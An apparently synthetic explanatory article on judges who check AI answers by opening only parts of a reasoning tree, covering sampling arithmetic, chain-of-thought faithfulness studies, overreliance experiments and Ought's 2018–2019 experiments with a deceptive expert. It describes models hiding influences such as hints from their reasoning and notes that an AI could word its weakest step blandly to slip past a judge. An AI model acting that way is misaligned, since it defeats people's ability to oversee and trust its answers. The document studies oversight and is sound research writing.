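# Expandable reasoning trees and judges with a limited inspection budget

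## Judging an answer by opening only part of its reasoning

Partial inspection means judging an answer after reading only some of the reasoning behind it. Auditors do this when they check a sample of a company's invoices. It matters in AI research because language models write out more reasoning than most readers can check. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave school and competition mathematics problems to a small open model, whose answers ran to hundreds of steps, and some to more than a thousand.

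The judge is the person or model that must accept or reject an answer it could not easily produce itself. Arranging the answer as a reasoning tree can make the judge's work manageable. The main claim, or root claim, is at the top, the subquestions it depends on are below it, and further subquestions or pieces of evidence are below those. Most items start closed, showing only their question and answer, and opening one reveals what is beneath it. The judge also has an inspection budget, a limit on how much it may open or read before deciding. Researchers have measured such budgets in openings, characters, questions and minutes.

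### An example: the museum pass

Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans to visit a museum four times in a year and asks an AI system whether the annual pass is worth buying. The system answers that the pass saves $150 and gives this tree:

- **Claim: an annual pass saves the family $150 over four visits.**
  - Q1. What does one visit cost? $100.
    - Q1a. What is an adult ticket? $30.
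    - Q1b. What is a child ticket? $20.
    - Q1c. Do both children pay? Yes.
  - Q2. What does the pass cost? $250.
    - Q2a. Which pass fits the family? The family pass.
    - Q2b. What is its price? $250.
  - Q3. What does the family save? 4 × $100 − $250 = $150.

Beneath each of the lettered items lies a piece of evidence, such as a line from the museum's price list.

The judge first sees the claim and the answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3, which agree with one another. Four visits at $100 come to $400, and subtracting $250 for the pass leaves $150. The judge opens Q1 and finds nothing wrong, since two adults at $30 and two children at $20 make $100. The judge sees the relevant line of the price list, that children under 4 enter free, only after opening Q1c. The two-year-old does not pay, so a visit costs $80, four visits cost $320, and the pass saves $70.

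The judge needed two openings, in the right order, to find the error. A judge who used two openings on Q2 and Q2b would have found nothing wrong. A judge opening items at random would usually miss the error, and would miss it more often in a larger tree. Here the wording of a closed item guided the judge. "Do both children pay?" looks worth checking to anyone who remembers that one of the children is two years old.

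Error detection means concluding that something in the tree is wrong. Naming Q1c as the place is error localisation, which is harder and more useful to whoever has to fix the answer. A judge who accepts the $150 shows overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from an AI. If the system had given the correct tree, ending in $70, reporting a mistake in it would be a false alarm. A judge who rejects everything never overrelies on the system but is of no use, so detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates.

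### Three ways of showing the reasoning

An interface can show the judge different amounts of the same reasoning. Full display shows all of it at once, which for the museum means every subquestion and the price list. Summary display shows only a condensed version, such as "four visits cost $400 and the pass costs $250, so you save $150". Display on request hides the reasoning until the judge asks for it, for example with a tree like the museum one or a single button that unfolds the whole argument.

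Each display has a weakness. The summary of the museum answer contains no visible contradiction, so a judge who sees nothing else can reject the answer only on suspicion. Full display includes the decisive line, but a judge with two minutes to read forty pages will read only some of them. Display on request lets judges inspect the steps they doubt most, which helps only if they tend to doubt the right ones. Experiments are needed to show whether judges catch more errors when they choose what to open. No study appears to have compared all three displays under one fixed budget, so the evidence comes from studies that each tested part of the comparison.

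### Where the question comes from

Factored cognition splits difficult thinking into small tasks for people who do not know the big picture. The non-profit organisation Ought took up the idea in 2018. Its *Factored Cognition* page starts with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but may hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who may delegate in turn. In a talk that May, Ought described a tree of questions and answers in which each worker has a budget to distribute over subquestions. Workers could also pass around pointers to texts too long to include and expand them when needed, much as a judge opens a closed item. The motive was safety. If people must endorse every small step, a harmful result requires a whole series of endorsements, which the speaker called "far from a guarantee" but a better starting point. At this stage the budget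 limited the work of producing an answer. By October 2019, Ought (2019) had moved to factored evaluation, which splits the judgment of an answer into small questions, each settled by someone who sees only a part. Its judges could read just 650 characters. Ought (2020) then applied the method to trees of claims and quotations.

The other source is explainable AI, a field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to the people they affect. At first, users could mostly only read its explanations, not interact with them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argued that the right explanation depends on the audience, since a house seeker refused a mortgage and a developer debugging the system have different concerns, and that users should therefore be able to ask follow-up questions and drill down into a first explanation. Practitioners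 interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) were most dissatisfied with being unable to interact with an explanation once they had it, and 22 of 26 called custom questions important. The working definition in *X-SYS* (2026) counts an explanation as interactive when a user's actions can change which model or explanation the user sees, compares or tests, which includes opening a branch of a tree. However, a 2024 survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that interaction had mixed effects on understanding, and in one study interactive explanations appeared to reinforce people's biases. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) applied interactive explanations to the step-by-step reasoning of language models.

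### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

A judge who opens a tree may want to know whether the argument is sound, meaning that its steps are true and the claim follows from them. The judge may also want to know whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used. These steps are the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before its answer. A tree shown to a judge may be a rearranged trace, or the model may have written it afterwards.

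A tree can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the family had said it would love to own a pass, and the model would have recommended one whatever the prices were. A correct tree ending in $70 would then be sound but unfaithful. The faulty tree could be faithful, if the model actually assumed that both children pay and computed $150 from that. A judge needs only the price list to reject the $150, however the model reached it. But the price list doesn't help a judge who wants to know whether the system tailors its answers to customers' wishes.

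Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down further. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the account must include every critical cause. They also list soundness but concede that it cannot be a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use "sound" differently. They call an explanation sound when the factors it cites did influence the answer, which is an aspect of faithfulness in the sense used above.

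Researchers often assume that a model's written chain of thought reflects its real computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, dated April 2024 to June 2025, and estimated that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Experiments with human judges mostly avoid it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, for instance, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from the form in which a reader sees it. They ask whether the form helps people understand the structure of the reasoning, find errors in it and trust it to the right degree, but not whether the trace shows how the model really reasoned.

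Unfaithful reasoning causes one difficulty even for a judge who cares only about soundness. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in a written step and silently correct it later, such as giving a triangle's longest side as 16 and then using 13 in the sum. An error deep in a tree therefore does not prove the root claim wrong. The judge has to carry the correction up the tree, as with the $80 visit, and see whether the root claim changes.

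### Does splitting a question up make the reasoning faithful?

If a model built its answer from the subanswers in the tree, checking the tree would also check how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether prompting can make a model answer this way. They compared three formats. In a plain chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one pass. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it also works in one pass but writes subquestions and their answers. In factored decomposition, the model first lists subquestions, then answers each in a fresh context without the original question or the other subquestions. It fills those answers into the questions that depend on them, repeats until it has what it needs, and answers the original question from the collected list.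 For example, to decide whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model separately answers what animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.

The test used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. To see whether the model relied on its reasoning, the researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. To look for hidden influences, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. They had already found that the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning.

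| Format | Accuracy | Answers that change after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions made the model depend on it much more, but also left the model more open to the user's suggestion than ordinary prose did. Only answering the subquestions in isolation reduced that influence, and it lowered accuracy by about four points. So formatting the reasoning as a tree is no evidence of how the answer arose. The percentages in the middle column are hard to interpret in absolute terms, because a planted mistake need not change a yes-or-no answer. A different bias, example questions whose correct answer was always "A", produced no clear difference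 between the formats. The researchers noted that they tested one model on four tasks and had no access to its true reasoning.

Later results are less encouraging. In 2025, researchers tested models trained to reason at length by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint and checking whether the model's output disclosed using it. According to the summary by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test, the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the reasoning training. The rates clearly depend on the test, and some researchers think such hints overstate the problem, but all of them are well below 100%.

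Whether a model uses its written steps also depends on how hard the task is for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The alteration led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. In matched comparisons, difficulty explained far more of the difference than the kind of alteration did. So a model like this may well add up a sum as easy as the museum's without using the tree it wrote.

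A reader also cannot tell from the text which steps influenced the answer. Du and colleagues restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning to see how often it arrived at the same final answer. One step left the probability of that answer unchanged and another raised it from about 52% to about 94%, though both read like routine self-checking. Language models asked to pick out the influential steps beat a simple baseline but stayed well below the best score possible given the measurement noise. This matters less to a judge checking whether the reasoning is sound, because the tree shows that the $100 depends on Q1c.

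Luo and colleagues reimplemented factored decomposition for three open models from 2026 and tested it on 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. They scored faithfulness as the correlation between how much each piece of information moved the answer and how often the explanation credited it. The method raised the score from 0.780 to 0.825, from 0.733 to 0.781 and from 0.622 to 0.717, though the intervals overlapped for all three models. It did not reduce the number of hidden influences in the one model for which they report a count. They attribute this to the model still seeing the whole question while it chooses subquestions, which lets an influence it never mentions shape the choice. In the museum case, a model swayed by the family's enthusiasm might never ask whether four visits a year is realistic, and the judge would have no closed item on that point to open.

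## How many errors a fixed number of openings can catch

### Opening steps at random

Suppose an answer rests on n steps, k of them wrong, and a judge opens b steps at random. The judge misses every error when all b openings land on correct steps. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b steps out of n, and C(n − k, b) of them contain only correct steps, so the chance of opening at least one wrong step is:

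1 − C(n − k, b) / C(n, b)

A judge who opens five of 50 steps at random has a 10% chance of hitting an error if there is only one. The chance of hitting at least one is 19% with two errors and about 42% with five. The judge would have to open 25 steps for a 50% chance of hitting a single error, and 45 for a 90% chance.

Random checks therefore catch careless answers much more often than nearly correct ones, though one mistake can still ruin an answer, as it did in the museum tree.

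### What a clean check is worth

A judge who opens five steps and finds nothing wrong should trust the answer a little more, by an amount that depends on how often a flawed answer would pass the same check. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 50-step answer is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error. A flawless answer always passes and a flawed one passes 90% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an answer which passed is flawless is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%, up from 50%. If flawed answers contained five errors each, the chance would be 63%.

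*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) defines the Predictive Value of Pass as the probability that an answer is reliable given that it passes. It equals p / (p + (1 − p)q), where p is the judge's initial confidence that the answer is reliable and q is the chance that an unreliable answer passes. The paper proves that this value never rises when an answer grows longer while the number of errors and the number of checks stay the same. With even initial odds and five checks, an unreliable answer with 10 claims, two of them false, passes 22% of the time, and a pass means the answer is reliable with probability 82%. Adding 70 true claims raises the unreliable answer's chance of passing to 88% and lowers that probability to 53%.

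Solving the formula for the budget gives the smallest number of openings that is enough. For a pass to be 80% reliable, a judge facing two false claims must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90%, the numbers are 7 and 53. The right target depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad answer loses L and accepting a good one gains V, accepting is worthwhile only when the reliability of a pass is at least L / (V + L). A judge who would lose four times as much from a bad answer as they would gain from a good one needs 80% reliability, and so must check half of the 80 claims.

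The drop is much smaller when the number of errors grows with the length of the answer. If a fifth of the claims are false, the value of a pass falls only from 82% to 76% as the answer grows from 10 to 80 claims. Errors are harder to catch in long answers that are almost entirely correct.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model by simulating random checks on artificial documents assembled from fact-checking datasets with known labels. The results matched the formula closely, but the simulated checkers followed the same rules as the formula, so the match confirms the arithmetic and is not evidence about real reviewers. In both, checkers never err and every claim matters equally. The calculation also needs a guess at how many errors a flawed answer contains, which a real judge rarely knows. The most important limitation here is that the judge picks claims at random from a flat list, with no idea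 which ones look doubtful.

### Following one branch down

A judge can choose which items in a reasoning tree to open, but must open the upper items to reach the lower ones. Suppose a tree has three levels below the root claim, and the root and every item above the bottom level each have four items directly beneath them. The tree has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 items to open, and one path from top to bottom takes three openings. If one of the 64 bottom items contains an error, a judge who picks the branch leading to it with probability 0.8 at each level reaches it with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, compared with 1 in 64 for a judge who picks at random.

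A judge choosing blindly would do better with a flat list of the 64 bottom items than with the tree. Three random openings from the list would hit the faulty item 4.7% of the time, while blind descent through the tree would reach it 1.6% of the time, because it uses two of its three openings on the way down. The tree lets a judge follow a trail toward the error, and the table gives the probability of reaching it for trails of different quality.

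| Chance of picking the right branch at each level | 3 levels (84 items, 3 openings) | 5 levels (1,364 items, 5 openings) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

The larger tree has sixteen times as many items but needs only two more openings, so a judge with a good guide to which items to open catches nearly as many errors as trees grow, while a judge with a poor guide misses almost all of them. The gain from descent depends on how well the judge can tell which closed items hide errors, whether from an implausible answer, a question that invites doubt or an opponent who points to the faulty branch.

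The signal can also be missing at one level and strong at the next. In the museum tree, "What does one visit cost? $100" looks quite normal, and the suspicious question about the two children appears only after the judge opens it. A judge who picks blindly among the visible closed items has a 1/3 chance of opening Q1 first and then a 1/5 chance of opening Q1c, so two openings find the error with probability 1/15, or about 7%. With three openings, one of which can go to waste, the chance is 11/60, or about 18%. (Q3 counts as a closed item here, though there is only a sum to see.)

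*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) gives a general limit on how much a weak signal can help. In its model, a decision-maker takes a quick look at K records and then carefully verifies at most B of them. A fraction p of the records are informative, meaning that verifying them reveals something about the question at hand. The quick look gives a hint about which records these are, and J measures the hint's quality as the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about a record. In a tree, the records are the closed items in view, verifying an item means opening it, and the informative items are those with an error beneath them.

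The main theorem states that the information gained is at most

I × B × (p + √(ln 2 / 2) × √(JK / B)),

where I is what one informative verification contributes. The p inside the brackets is the hit rate of random openings, and the square-root term is the most that hints can add to it. When J is zero, the judge is back to opening at random.

For example, suppose a judge can open five of 50 closed items, each with a 2% chance of being faulty. The uncertainty about whether a given item is faulty is about 0.14 bits. A hint worth 0.001 bits removes less than 1% of that uncertainty, yet it raises the ceiling on the hit rate from 2% to 7.9%. The judge would probably not reach the ceiling. If suspicion follows a bell curve across items and the judge opens the five most suspicious, You's formula for that strategy gives a hit rate of roughly 2.9%.

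When a judge can open only a few items, the benefit of scanning more closed ones depends heavily on how the strength of the hints is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the benefit grows only logarithmically with the number scanned. The benefit grows much faster if a few items look far more suspicious than the rest. A judge with few openings therefore gains more from an occasional item that looks very suspicious than from slightly better hints everywhere.

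Lei You assumes that all the hints arrive before any verification, but in a tree each opening reveals new items, and the judge can change course. In the model, every verification also uses the same amount of the budget and always shows whether the record was informative. The model leaves out adversaries, although Lei You points out that producers can craft records that appear sound on a quick look. An AI system could do this by phrasing its weakest subquestion as blandly as possible. The 0.8 in the descent example is also an assumption, and only experiments can show what real judges achieve.

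### Opening the right step and missing the error

The figures so far assume that a judge who opens a faulty step notices the fault. If the judge notices it with probability s, the chance of catching a single error is multiplied by s. With s = 0.7, the guided descent succeeds 36% of the time instead of 51%, and five random openings among 50 steps catch a lone error 7% of the time instead of 10%. With five errors, the chance of catching at least one falls from 42% to 31%, a slightly smaller relative loss, because a judge who overlooks one error may notice another. Extra budget cannot make up for a low s, because a judge who opened all 50 steps would still miss a lone error 30% of the time.

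Telling the judge what to look for may raise s. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same language model two tasks on research-level mathematics. In one, it judged whether a whole solution was valid. In the other, it received the solution with one proposed error and judged whether that error was real and serious. They measured how often the model ranked a random good case above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

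In the full system, a model splits a solution in two, splits the parts again, and looks for errors in every piece. Another step then checks each proposed error. At a setting that wrongly rejected no more than 5% of valid research-level solutions, the system rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% when the model voted repeatedly on whole solutions. Most of the benefit of splitting came within two rounds. The model searched every piece and always had the complete solution in view, so this isn't partial inspection. Still, the result suggests that a closed item helps more when it comes with a specific doubt than when it is only marked as doubtful.

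### Why judges stop before the budget runs out

Many judges stop well short of their budget, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, each wrong answer has a single faulty step among 50, and catching it saves $100. One random opening catches an error once in 500 tries, so it is worth 20 cents on average. In the 84-item tree, a guided descent of three openings finds the error in a wrong answer with probability 0.512, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.512 × $100 = $5.12, or about $1.70 an opening. A judge whose time costs 50 cents an opening should skip the random check and make the guided one.

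For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave usable answers about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Those who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the system, or that checking defeated the purpose: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Among the reasons for checking, 11% of the 890 mentioned results that looked suspicious. These people used suspicion to decide what to check, as a judge might when choosing which parts of a reasoning tree to open. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. The answers are self-reported, and respondents probably overstate how much they check.

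Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, turned the idea into a theory and tested it. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. An explanation would then help only if it made checking take much less effort than the alternatives.

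Across five studies, 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

- **Harder mazes.** When people saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting made no clear difference on the small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50.
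- **Harder explanations.** Some participants got the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"). They overrelied more than those with highlighting, and about as much as those with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance was 0%. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** Among 114 people, raising the reward for a correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 lowered overreliance.
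- **Willingness to pay.** In a study of 76 people, participants gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 to get the highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

For reasoning trees, the most relevant comparison is between highlighted and written paths, because they had the same content and differed only in how much effort they took to use. A tree might make a long argument easier to check, as highlighting did for the maze. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues made every wrong explanation contain a visible violation, while a false subanswer in a real tree can seem correct. The mazes were also low-stakes puzzles, which some participants enjoyed.

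*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) works out when a perfectly rational person would accept an AI's advice without checking it. Suppose a correct decision earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and the effort of working the problem out oneself costs λ. The person accepts the advice if the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ / (γ + β). If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $1, and the effort costs 20 cents, the margin is ten percentage points, so someone who would be right 84% of the time alone will accept advice that is right only 75% of the time. Higher stakes shrink the margin but don't remove it.

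A follow-up experiment tested whether bonuses would make people put in more effort. With AI advice, 180 people classified up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. One group received £0.06 for each correct answer. Another received £0.03 for each correct answer, plus £0.03 if they had solved the image themselves. A third received £0.03 for each correct answer, plus £0.06 for solving the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. People simply accepted the advice on 50.5% of images without a bonus, 13.0% with the bonus on every image and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. With the bonus on every image, people often chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, and some said they did it for the money. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people tend to beat the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.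 If judges were paid for each opening, they would probably open many parts of the tree but read little of what they opened.

Other tests of higher stakes had different results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and supplied AI advice that was almost always wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one. Where people could choose whether to see the advice, these stakes cut requests for it from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another. With advice available, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and, where the advice appeared automatically, from 7% to 14%. People without any AI got between 27% and 33% right. Stakes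 made people more careful but undid only part of the harm from the advice. The advice came with no reasoning to open, so these experiments test only the benefit side of the theory.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found no statistically significant gain from offering human raters a bonus for accuracy. Unassisted raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. With two kinds of AI assistance, raters offered the bonus did slightly worse, though not significantly, and the bonus did not reduce overreliance on the AI.

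Evidence on the effort of checking is no more settled. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found no kind of explanation that improved reliance over advice alone. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers against a source document. People accepted more answers when they also had an explanation written by a language model than when they had only the document. Acceptance rose even for answers that are hard to validate, which may reflect a wish to avoid effort. An explanation that is easy to read therefore does not always lead people to check, and it can make accepting the answer feel safe enough that they stop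 looking.

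## Ought's judges with a reading limit, 2018 to 2019

The people in the checking experiments above could have looked harder and often chose not to. In Ought's experiments of 2018 and 2019, people tried hard to get an answer right, but software strictly limited how much each of them could read. They decided for themselves which parts of a larger problem to look into.

### Pointers and shared budgets

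Ought's March 2018 design document *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* assumes workers who have 15 minutes each and can pass subquestions to one another. Workers can't pass on a long text this way, because nobody could read a list of a million numbers in 15 minutes, let alone copy it into a question.

Ought's solution was the pointer, a short label that stands for hidden content. If one worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?". That worker can reveal a number with the command "View", or use the label in a subquestion such as "Is #1 equal to 1?" without revealing the number. One label can stand for a whole book. Viewing it shows the first sentence and a new label for the rest, so a worker can read piece by piece and stop at any point.

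Unlike a closed item in the museum tree, the label "#1" doesn't indicate what is behind it, so a worker has to use the surrounding sentence to decide whether to look.

A worker who asked a subquestion gave it a budget out of their own and got back whatever was left over. For example, a worker with a budget of 100 calls to other workers might allow 40 for one subquestion. If answering it used only 10, the worker would have 90 left for everything else.

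The taxonomy also describes how a mistake by the worker at the top makes the final answer wrong, and how a mistake lower down can spread upward when the people who use the result are careless. *Networks of Workspaces*, in which Ought chose a design to build, proposed letting later workers return to any part of the tree and improve it. It described recursive question-answering without this feature as "challenging" and listed the handling of budgets as an open question.

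### The 2018 sessions

Ought built Mosaic, a web app for such trees. By July 2018, Ought had tried it only informally, with one person doing all the work, and planned to have a human manager hand out tasks to a group. Managing the tasks by hand proved harder than expected, so the developers wrote an automatic scheduler. It kept two people from working on the same question at once and made sure subquestions were settled before the questions that depended on them.

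Toward the end of the year, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation) and similar places. In all but one session, they worked together on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one question from the tree at a time, and in most sessions had about 90 seconds to answer it or break it into smaller questions.

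Ought tried several ways of keeping each person's share of the work small. In early internal tests, participants followed rules such as not expanding too many pointers. Ought dropped these rules because it was simpler to let people do whatever the app allowed. The 90-second limit forced people to split up the work but made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. By December, Ought preferred to limit text, for example to 400 characters read and written per question.

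A limit on characters seems better suited to partial inspection than a limit on seconds, because a judge with 400 characters can take as long as necessary to decide what to open, while a judge with 90 seconds uses up the budget deciding. A long item also uses more of a character budget than a short one. If the budget counted openings instead, whoever wrote the tree could make it look easy to check by packing a lot of text into each item.

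Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when the work was split up, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. To save time, Ought added "oracles", users with no budget limit and full background information. Oracles answered the subquestions that would teach researchers the least about whether splitting works. In the museum case, an oracle could state that the pass costs $250, so that the other participants could spend their time on the price of a visit.

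Oracles speed up an experiment, but someone who knows the whole problem has to decide which parts are difficult. A judge checking an AI system's answer usually has no such person to help, and most of the work of checking is finding the difficult parts.

Participants also had trouble agreeing on whether to use all the time allotted to a question or return any they had no good use for. They proposed various norms but weren't yet following any consistently.

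At the same time, Ought tested dividing work among people without a tree. In an app called Relay, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns, leaving notes for whoever came next. They solved four of 40 puzzles in 281 turns. The result is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone, and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Ought called all these experiments exploratory. On the SAT questions, it found the approach "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

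### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought began asking participants to judge answers instead of producing them. For example, rather than listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might choose whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question of which nouns the sentence contained.

Ought made the change partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. It also saw no need to rebuild the abilities of experts or AI systems out of small steps if they could already give good answers. The third reason was that a judgment of which answer is better can serve as a reward for training a machine learning model, while a record of people solving a problem in pieces provides examples to imitate.

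Producing an answer of any interesting complexity also took an extremely large tree. Oracles could fill in most of it, and an adversary could choose the remaining part to expand by looking for a place where splitting the question fails. Ought noticed that a set-up like this was already close to judging a finished answer.

### The 650-character judge

The new experiments gave judges less information than the experts they had to supervise. They worked as follows:

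1. A judge receives a question about a text, such as what the author of a music review on the website Pitchfork thinks of the album.
2. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so can never read the whole review.
3. Two experts who can read all of it each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer.
4. The judge may ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.
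5. Each of those questions starts a new round. Both experts answer it, and a different judge, under the same rules, decides which answer is honest.
6. The process ends when judges choose without asking anything further.

The experts could lie about almost everything except quotations from the text and their locations in it. However far the questions went, a judge could eventually compare two real passages.

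Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gave an example in a June 2019 talk. The text was a long Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One answer was that it had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound possible to someone who has never heard of the project.

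The judge asks for the best argument that Project Habakkuk could have worked and is told that the television show *MythBusters* proved that a boat can be built from pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong, and the other replies that some claims refute it. A second judge, who has to choose between these replies, asks whether the claims are true and whether they would refute the argument if they were. A third judge has to decide whether they are true and sees two quotations from the article. In one, the show found that pykrete was bulletproof, and in the other, its makers built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier could be built the same way. The third judge can now decide easily without knowing anything about the project.

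The dishonest expert can still mislead people despite the rule about quotations. The sentence about bulletproof pykrete is genuine but irrelevant to whether the material works at scale, and the third judge has to notice that.

A judge in this game builds the tree by asking questions, whereas the museum judge opens items that the AI system wrote. Asking questions lets the judge raise a point that the museum tree leaves out, such as whether four visits a year is realistic, but the judge has to think of it first.

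Ought told the honest expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible, and it rewarded the other expert for tricking the judge. Stuhlmüller said that the honest expert should eventually receive a reward too, but for the time being Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing".

### Results

In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. That would require showing that judges consistently pick the honest answer even against a very strong malicious expert. The update gives no success rate, but it describes three difficulties.

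The first was that participants didn't develop good ways of questioning on their own. Ought had treated the experiment as a game, expecting participants who received feedback to discover which questions to ask. They developed some interesting tactics, but many worked only for the particular rules or for Pitchfork reviews. Ought's own staff also found it difficult to devise good strategies. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate fully on the problem. This is the team's assessment, not a measured result, but it suggests that most people given a free choice of questions about an AI's answer would not choose them well, since Ought's participants had practice and feedback and still struggled.

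Another problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or text, and a single misreading could let the malicious expert win. Suppose a judge's decision depends on three subanswers, and each of the four judges involved is right 90% of the time. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Ought began giving the same task to several people and letting them vote. If three people vote on each decision and their mistakes are independent, each vote is right about 97% of the time, and the chance that all four votes are right rises to about 89%. This triples the work in the example, and it helps much less if a misleading quotation fools all three voters in the same way.

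The trees also grew too large. The most extreme one ran for more than two months without reaching a decision on the original question. It contained 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 people worked on it. Each subquestion needs at least three assignments, two for experts and one for a judge, and this tree averaged about 4.6.

The rule of six questions does little to prevent this growth. If every judge used all six, the tree would have 6 subquestions at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third. Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path through the tree to explore.

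### Four strategies for the judge

Ought collected four strategies from participants and staff. The museum pass example shows how they differ. Suppose the malicious expert says the pass saves $150, the honest one says $70, and only the experts can read the price list.

In Erol Can Akbaba's "Claim Validation", the judge splits each answer into separate claims, such as the cost of a visit and the cost of the pass. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In Liam Donovan's "Malicious Credences", the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of the answers are likely to mislead, and what evidence would most help the judge decide. The honest expert should point to the claim that both children pay, but the malicious expert can point to something else, so the judge still has to decide whom to follow.

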